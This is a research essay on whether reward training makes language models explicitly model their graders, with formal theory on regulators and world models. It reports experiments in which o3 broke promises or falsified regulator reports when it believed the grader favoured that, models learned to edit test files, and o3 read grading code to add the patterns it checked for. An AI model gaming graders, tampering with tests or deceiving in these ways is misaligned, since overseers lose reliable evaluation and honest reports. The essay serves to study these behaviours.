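| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
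|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late version's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times higher under one belief than under the other, while the early version's were about twice as high. The same contrast appeared in a second task, where the model could get ahead by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Most of the change therefore came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because all the documents discuss honesty. Comparing the two sets removes most of this effect, which an experiment with only one set could not have separated from deference to the grader.

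### What reward training added

The documents supplied the specific belief in these experiments, since nothing in o3's training could have taught it that graders like single quotes. Reward training seems to have made such a belief affect the model's behavior more strongly. This requires learning much less than a grader's detailed errors would, so it is more plausible when each score conveys very little information.

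A general tendency to follow instructions doesn't explain the result well. A model that obeyed any authority it had read about would have no reason to favor the grader over OpenAI's leadership, and any preference for the grader wouldn't necessarily grow during training.

Better recall is harder to rule out. If an early version already favored the grader slightly but often forgot what the documents claimed, a later version that remembered them more often would show a larger gap even if its preferences had not changed. The gaps between the other authorities changed little, but this is only partial evidence against better recall, because a model that cares equally about users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it remembered the documents. If the model cares more about users than about European law, however, better recall should have widened that gap, which changed comparatively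 little. Højmark and colleagues also examined recall, the length of the model's reasoning and several other possible causes, and concluded that none adequately explained the trend.

The comparison also can't show where the tendency began. The earliest of the four versions had already received some reinforcement learning, and its gap on the honesty task was above zero. Pretraining may have given o3 a concept of graders and a slight inclination to please them, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind, in which the outcome of reward training depends on the model's initial tendencies.

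The trend comes from a single run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it defer to graders, perhaps because it was shorter or less varied than o3's. Or training on the documents may not have given Olmo the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result with a new model could simply mean the setup needs more work.

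People also disagree about what motive the late version of o3 had. OpenAI reports that by the end of the run, the model's written reasoning about its training and testing had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Some people who saw this reasoning concluded that the model simply wanted reward in its current task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects that conclusion in favor of "we can't tell what it is". The changed-evaluator test can't settle this either, because a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants to avoid being retrained would both follow the grader. The motive doesn't affect the narrower question of whether the model uses information about its grader.

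### Models that learned to cheat their tests

A model can learn a narrow trick for fooling one grader without becoming more sensitive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues could check this using versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks. Automatic tests were the only source of reward, and both models learned to edit the test files.

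When documents described a grader's supposed taste in Python style, the cheating models followed it more than the original models did. On short programming problems, the difference in how often a model used the style the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit the models had learned, so they should have had no more effect than before if the models had learned only to edit test files. On other tasks the effect was generally in the same direction, but one set of tasks gave unclear results for Kimi.

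The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general claim that training on shortcuts teaches a model to represent the evaluator as separate from the task. The result for gpt-oss-120b supports this, because the trained model responded to a new fact about its grader that was unrelated to the exploit it had practiced. Kimi is a weaker example. Redwood's researchers noticed that gpt-oss-120b began seeking reward sooner than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, so how much a model learns about graders in general may vary a good deal even when the exploit is the same.

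Both models were trained against ordinary software tests, which have no learned preferences that a policy could pick up. Training against a neural reward model might produce less of this general sensitivity, since a policy can often raise its score with small changes of style, without having to model how the score is calculated.

### Reasoning about graders, spoken and unspoken

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention graders without being prompted to. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke this, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The two versions mentioned graders about equally often, but their beliefs about the grader affected their behavior on the honesty task to very different degrees. Counting mentions therefore seems to be a poor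 substitute for changing a model's belief about the grader and measuring how its behavior changes.

Some of these actions don't require the model to have stored anything about the grader. On some tasks, o3 searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts. In one case it found a file that checked for a particular code pattern, and added that pattern to a program that didn't need it. Reward training may have taught the model to look for such files, but the details of this grader came from the file. If the grader changed, the model's behavior would therefore change as soon as it read the new version.

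Researchers using interpretability tools have also found signs that models were aware of graders they didn't mention. Højmark and colleagues summarize two of Anthropic's reports from 2026. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of the episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat from harder ones. The model's representations of the two kinds of environment grew further apart during training, and its unspoken reasoning about graders increased. When researchers suppressed the representation of a grader in the activations, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

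The Fable 5 result comes closer to a complete probe test than the earlier searches for learned feedback in small models, because it includes a comparison over the course of training and an intervention. However, a fall in reward after the intervention is ambiguous, since almost any disturbance to a model's activations can make it perform worse. The evidence would be more convincing if equally large changes in random directions lowered reward much less. A model could also represent that a grader is present, or that it would be easy to cheat, without being able to predict how the grader would score a particular answer.

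### One grader or many

If reward training can make a model more attentive to graders, the effect probably depends on the kind of training. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model to study this, predicts that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers a wider variety of environments (types of task, each with its grader).

Training in many environments can favor learning to work out what the current grader rewards over learning tricks that each work in only one environment. As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 1,000 updates. In a single environment, it can practice both approaches on all 1,000. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, it can practice each trick on only ten. But if practice at working out what graders reward is a tenth as useful in other environments, that skill gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109 updates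 in every environment, nearly eleven times as many as the local trick.

*Physics of RL* analyzes a more detailed model of the same competition, in which some of the policy's answers involve reasoning about reward and the rest don't. Both approaches improve with use and can eventually earn a perfect score, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to others. Adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting frequency, provided that it scores better on average at the start and carries over at least as well as the environment-specific tricks it competes with.

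The starting frequency matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does occasionally. The post compares its equations to replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe competition between variants. If p is the share of answers that involve reward-seeking, the simplest equation of this kind is

rate of change of log(p/(1 − p)) = average reward with reward-seeking − average reward without it

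A strategy that starts in 1 of 10,000 answers needs its log-odds to rise by 9.2 to reach half of all answers, while one that starts in 1 of 100 needs a rise of 4.6. With the same reward advantage, the rarer strategy takes twice as long. Text about graders could therefore affect the outcome by making a model more likely to think about graders to begin with.

A trait can also spread without helping a model score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success. In one experiment, researchers tracked three features of a model's activations during 20 training steps on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later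 became stronger or weaker. Reasoning about a grader could therefore become more common just because it tends to appear in long, careful answers that score well for other reasons.

If the prediction is right, a policy trained against a single frozen reward model will usually need only local tricks. The networks that altered handwritten digits fit this pattern. Even those trained against three classifiers had no information about which one would judge a given image, so they could only learn changes that worked on all of them. A language model can often identify its grader from the task's wording or the files that come with it. Training against many graders could therefore teach it to identify the grader and adapt its answer, which requires an explicit model of the grader more than a fixed set of habits does.

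This would be awkward for developers, because using several different reward models is also a way to stop a policy from exploiting any one model's errors. More varied graders could reduce the number of exploits a policy stores but increase its incentive to consider which grader is scoring it.

The prediction depends on what else carries over between environments. Doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards the intended result. More varied environments favor reward-seeking only if some graders reward something else, or if thinking about the grader helps the model do the task. A commenter on *Physics of RL* adds that reward-seeking takes extra reasoning, which may gain the model nothing if it still needs all the local skills to score highly.

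Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and reports testing it on several training setups and models. To test the prediction about variety, *Physics of RL* proposes giving a small model a known advantage from reasoning about reward, then training copies of it on one environment or on several. Running the changed-evaluator test on those copies would show whether variety had made them rely more on their beliefs about their graders or only mention graders more often.

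## Where the line between implicit and explicit modeling falls

People who disagree about whether a policy models its evaluator are often applying different standards. The loosest, a recovery criterion, requires only that an outsider can extract information about the evaluator from the policy. An access criterion also requires that the policy itself can readily use that information. A choice criterion requires that the policy does use it to choose among outputs it hasn't tried.

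| System | Can an outsider recover information about the evaluator? | Can the system readily use it? | Does it use it to choose among untried outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that always outputs 3 | Yes, the location of the peak | Only by giving that answer | No |
| Network trained to fool a frozen classifier | Probably some | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Chatbot trained with a KL penalty | Yes in the ideal case, given the reference model | Not as scores, without the reference model | Unknown |
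| Chatbot with its value head, during training | Yes | Yes | No, the training program uses it |
| Late version of o3, after reading about its grader | Yes, the belief it read about | Yes | Yes, on the tasks tested |

### What an outsider can recover

Experimenters can often check the recovery criterion from a policy's outputs, without understanding the policy's internals. But recovery may depend mostly on what the experimenter supplies. Suppose a policy's weights included an encrypted copy of its reward model. Anyone with the key could recover the whole reward model, but the policy itself could not use it. Rewards recovered from log-ratios are a milder case, since computing them requires a reference model that the policy normally runs without.

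A trivial model can also be enough to meet this criterion. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that update consistently as new input arrives. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C, the simplest interpretation assigns every state of the thermostat the belief that the room is somewhere in that range. The thermostat's model is trivial because this belief is true and never changes.

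Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. They regard the model as part of an observer's stance toward the system, so different observers could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. By the same reasoning, one could say that a policy that always outputs 3 "believes" its evaluator is one of the many that score 3 highest.

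### The good regulator theorem

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to guarantee something stronger. The theorem applies to a system in which events occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each event, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are as predictable as possible.

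The theorem is that the simplest regulator to achieve this gives one fixed response to each event. To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator responds to some event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

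For example, suppose two events are equally likely. The regulator always produces outcome A after one of them, and produces A or B with equal probability after the other. A then occurs 75% of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Always producing A would reduce the entropy to zero.

The regulator's responses are now a function of the system's events, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They add that regulators that aren't models in this sense can be just as successful, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function could be constant, giving the same response to every event. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model of the system, however complicated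 the system was.

Correspondingly, the simplest optimal reward-trained policy would give one fixed answer to each prompt. The policy y = 2x does that, but it can't be used to predict how its evaluator would score a wrong answer.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead uses the length of the shortest program that could produce a system's output. The more a regulator shortens that program compared with no regulation, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share a lot of information. Because this result is probabilistic, it doesn't establish that every good regulator has a model, and the shared information could be entirely implicit.

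### Extracting a world model from a capable agent

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, and each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. They define a world model as an estimate of those probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may involve many steps in a set order, and must achieve it nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

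An outsider can then work out the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time. The agent presses one of two buttons, then pushes the door 100 times. If it pressed the left button, it needs at most k successes, and if it pressed the right button, it needs more than k. The right button gives a much better chance when k is 20, and the left one does when k is 40. A capable agent switches buttons when k is near 30, so the outsider can infer that the probability is about 0.3 by watching only the agent's first move for each k.

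If P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best agent, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and an agent with no avoidable failures, the bound is 0.065 when n is 101 and 0.0065 when n is 10,001. For an agent with δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.092 when n is 101. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate world model if it can handle long enough goals.

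The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they tested failed completely on some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. Even so, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach with its next move, whatever the environment's probabilities are. Nobody can learn those probabilities from the agent's behavior, because the same behavior is optimal for all of them.

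The original proof covers only agents that don't choose at random and can observe everything relevant about their environment. Chatbots sample their words, so the extension in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) is closer to their situation. Cifuentes shows that agents that choose at random must still learn their environment, although the estimates become less accurate and δ must be below one half. The button example illustrates this limit. An agent that picked a button by coin flip would succeed half the time overall, which is always at least half as good as the best choice, but its choices would reveal nothing.

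### What the same argument would need for evaluators

Training against one evaluator is more like pursuing a single immediate goal than many long-term ones. A policy that always answers 3 gets the highest possible score under both −(y − 3)² and −5(y − 3)², so its answers don't reveal which of the two it was trained against.

Success against many related evaluators would change this. Suppose the score is r(y) + cy, where r is a fixed evaluator and c is a number supplied with each task. The score's slope is zero at its highest point, so the slope of r there is −c. With c = 2, the best answer is 4 if r(y) is −(y − 3)² and 3.2 if it is −5(y − 3)². A policy that succeeds for every c therefore reveals the slope of r at each best answer, and an outsider can integrate these slopes to reconstruct r up to a constant. This works if r curves downward everywhere. With other shapes, some points may never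 be the best answer. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning has a similar requirement, since fully determining a reward takes optimal behavior from several environments.

A policy trained against 100 unrelated graders wouldn't necessarily need such detail. It could learn 100 sets of good habits and a way to recognize which grader was in use. Ruling this out would require graders that varied in more ways than the policy could memorize, and in ways that exposed the differences between second-best answers.

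*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator must build an internal model of the system it regulates. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and later learns which of many "games" it has to play. It must play optimally while storing as little as possible, and the games must be varied enough that any two different conclusions from the data would require different play in at least one game. The essay proves that the summary is then equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's possible states, given the data.

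When the thing being modeled is an evaluator, the data could be documents or past scores, and the games could be later tasks. A language model that reads about its grader and then faces an unfamiliar task fits the two-stage pattern. But its training seldom requires optimal play, and a large network may have little pressure to store only the minimum information. The proof also requires tasks that would distinguish every pair of evaluators the model might confuse, and training on ordinary prompts against one frozen reward model doesn't provide them.

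A full counterpart of the extraction theorem, if proved, would still mainly concern the recovery criterion. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an accurate world model might plan badly, and its choices would then be a poor guide to what it knows.

### What the system can readily use

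The access criterion is meant to exclude information that only an outsider could extract. The number 3,599 determines its prime factors, 59 and 61, but finding them takes arithmetic. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, bases the distinction on this kind of work, and counts information as explicit if a system can get it in constant time, without a calculation that grows with the size of the problem.

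In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a chess program's designer says of a rival's program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict the program's moves, but that rule isn't written anywhere in the program. The tendency emerges from other rules. Similarly, saying that a wordy chatbot thinks its grader likes long answers could accurately summarize its habits even if the chatbot stores no information about graders.

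By this standard, a value head makes information explicit, since one pass through the network gives a predicted score. But whether information is accessible depends on which part of a system needs it. In some GAN training, for example, the training program can access the simulated discriminator, but the generator can't.

A constant-time requirement also seems too strict for language models that reason in words. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens correctly working out how its grader would score an unusual answer. A harder case would have taken longer, so the model's knowledge of the grader wasn't available in constant time, but few people would call that knowledge implicit. A lookup table of past scores would be faster, but it couldn't help with a new answer.

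Cognitive psychologists usually call knowledge explicit if a person can put it into words, according to Kirsh (2009) in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*. This test works badly for chatbots, because training can change what they report. By this test, the knowledge of the model that exploited held-out biases would have gone from explicit to implicit when it learned to hide its objective, without any change in its habits.

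### What the system uses to choose

The choice criterion is closest to what people usually fear when they ask whether an AI models its evaluator. A policy that can predict scores for answers it has never tried could find an exploit without first being rewarded for it.

Requiring the policy to use its model of the evaluator can exclude too much. A chatbot might accurately predict what its grader would prefer, but ignore the prediction and give the answer it thinks is true. It would still have an explicit model of its grader. A model of the evaluator should therefore count as explicit if the rest of the policy can query it, even if it rarely does. Actual use is the best evidence of that ability.

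Evidence that a network uses an internal model is also hard to interpret. Some experiments edit a network's supposed world model and check whether its behavior changes to match. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent must already have a model of cause and effect to adapt successfully to such edits, so treating this as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning. The same caution applies to editing a policy's representation of its grader. The best evidence there would be a specific change in behavior that the experimenters predicted beforehand, such as a preference for shorter answers.

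The criterion also doesn't specify how accurate the model of the evaluator has to be. The late version of o3 acted on a single fact about what its grader preferred. That fact is enough to choose between two coding styles, but not to predict which of two similar programs a neural reward model would score higher. So one policy's explicit model of its evaluator can contain much less information than the implicit model in another policy's habits.

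### Whether reward training makes a policy represent reward

Some alignment researchers think people are too quick to assume that trained policies care about reward. They point out that in the simplest reinforcement learning methods, such as REINFORCE, the reward adjusts a policy's weights but is never an input to the policy. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations that led to the reward were about trash and cans, so the update strengthens those computations and doesn't create a thought about the button.

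Training selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, so the same researchers reject the argument that selecting for high reward must produce policies that seek it. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned a game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

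Critics reply that this describes only the simplest methods. When a policy shares a network with a value head, training the head also puts information about reward into layers the policy uses. Defenders answer that the policy still only observes its environment and acts, because only the training program uses the head's predictions.

Both sides describe the algorithm correctly, since a policy can have features that predict reward without using them to choose actions. Decision transformers, which take a desired reward as an input, are less ambiguous, as are game-playing systems that search for moves that score highly on a learned value function.

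Language models pose a bigger problem for the original argument, which assumed that a policy has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. That may be true of a robot network that starts from random weights, but not of a language model pretrained on text about reward models. One of the argument's main proponents has since conceded that pretraining makes such thoughts possible early on and that RLHF may well reinforce them. The growing influence of o3's beliefs about its grader is what one would expect if training reinforced such thoughts.

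### Seeking high evaluations and merely making them

A policy could consult an internal evaluator without caring about high evaluations. Alignment researchers have illustrated this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, while the other wants to work hard. Both can think of a few plans, judge them and pick the best. But the first child has a reason to look for mistakes in his mother's judgment, because he gains from any plan that would fool her. The second child has no such reason, because fooling her wouldn't help him work hard.

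Suppose a faulty copy of the toy evaluator −(y − 3)² has a narrow spike at y = 10, where it gives its highest score. An agent that seeks high evaluations would look for the spike and choose 10. An agent that wants to be close to 3 and uses the faulty copy as a guide would rather avoid the spike, but might be misled by it and choose 10 by mistake. Both agents meet the choice criterion, so finding an explicit model in a policy doesn't settle which kind of agent the policy is.

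The main objection is that someone still has to give the second child the right values, and training could easily produce a child who values difficulty instead of learning. That child would enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse grades. Any strong search for good plans will magnify a small error, whether in the mother's judgment or the child's values. Considering only two or three plans doesn't help much, because something had to select those plans from all the possible ones.

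Critics also question what it means for an agent to avoid errors in its own evaluations. If an agent can't reflect on its values, it has no separate standard by which to call an evaluation wrong. An agent that can reflect may try to avoid such errors, but an agent that seeks high evaluations may do the same if it has its own idea of what counts as a genuine evaluation. And people, who are supposed to resemble the second child, still talk themselves into cults and bad ideologies.

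Defenders accept that an agent with good values can be misled, but they argue that searching for an evaluator's errors is much more dangerous than occasionally running into one. This seems right. However, how much safer an agent with good values would be depends on how accurately training can instill those values, and we can't learn that from the thought experiment.

### Two systems built to use information about another system

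Researchers have built agents to hold explicit information about an evaluator or opponent. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a simulated agent to reach a green square on a small grid. A "caregiver" program gave it a reward of 0.4 for each success, while each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver's rewards stopped after 6,000 episodes, but training continued. An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square because moving now brought only penalties.

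A second agent also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for any action in any state. When the caregiver left, this network supplied the rewards, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed. The network also let agents trained on grids with one obstacle keep learning on grids with five. They did significantly better than agents whose weights were frozen when the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that still received the real rewards.

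When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the copy only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent learned to exploit the copy. It moved in loops that earned more and more internal reward while it reached the green square less often. The agent was overoptimizing against its own model of its evaluator, which shows that an explicit model can control what a policy learns even when the model is inaccurate.

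The copy easily meets the access criterion, since it can score any action, including ones the agent has never taken. It affects the agent's choices less directly. The agent's policy network picks each action without using the copy. The copy then scores the action, and further training on that score changes the policy. The agent uses its model of the caregiver to learn new habits, and would need a different design to compare possible actions before taking one.

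In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman), the researchers trained adversaries to beat fixed opponents at a simulated football game, and gave some of them information about the opponent's network while they played. The opponent's play largely determines how the adversary scores, though the opponent isn't a reward model. Ordinary adversaries saw only the field. Others also saw the opponent's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations of one of its last layers, or all of these.

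Adversaries that could see their opponent's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million, and they ended at a higher level. They don't need to store everything they use about the opponent, because they can read some of it at every step. In this way they resemble a language model that finds and reads its grading program.

Some of the advantage may not depend on the particular opponent. The adversaries started from random weights and had to learn to interpret images of the field, while the opponent's activations came from a network that could already do so. Seeing the activations also helped more than seeing the opponent's action probabilities and value estimate, even though those relate more directly to what the opponent will do. Casper and colleagues could test this by giving an adversary the activations of a different, equally good player.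 If it learned just as fast, the benefit would come mostly from a better description of the game.

The adversary also has access only to the opponent's response to the current position, so it can't check how the opponent would respond after a pass it hasn't made. To choose among untried moves by the opponent's response, it would need to predict the position each move leads to and run the opponent's network on it.
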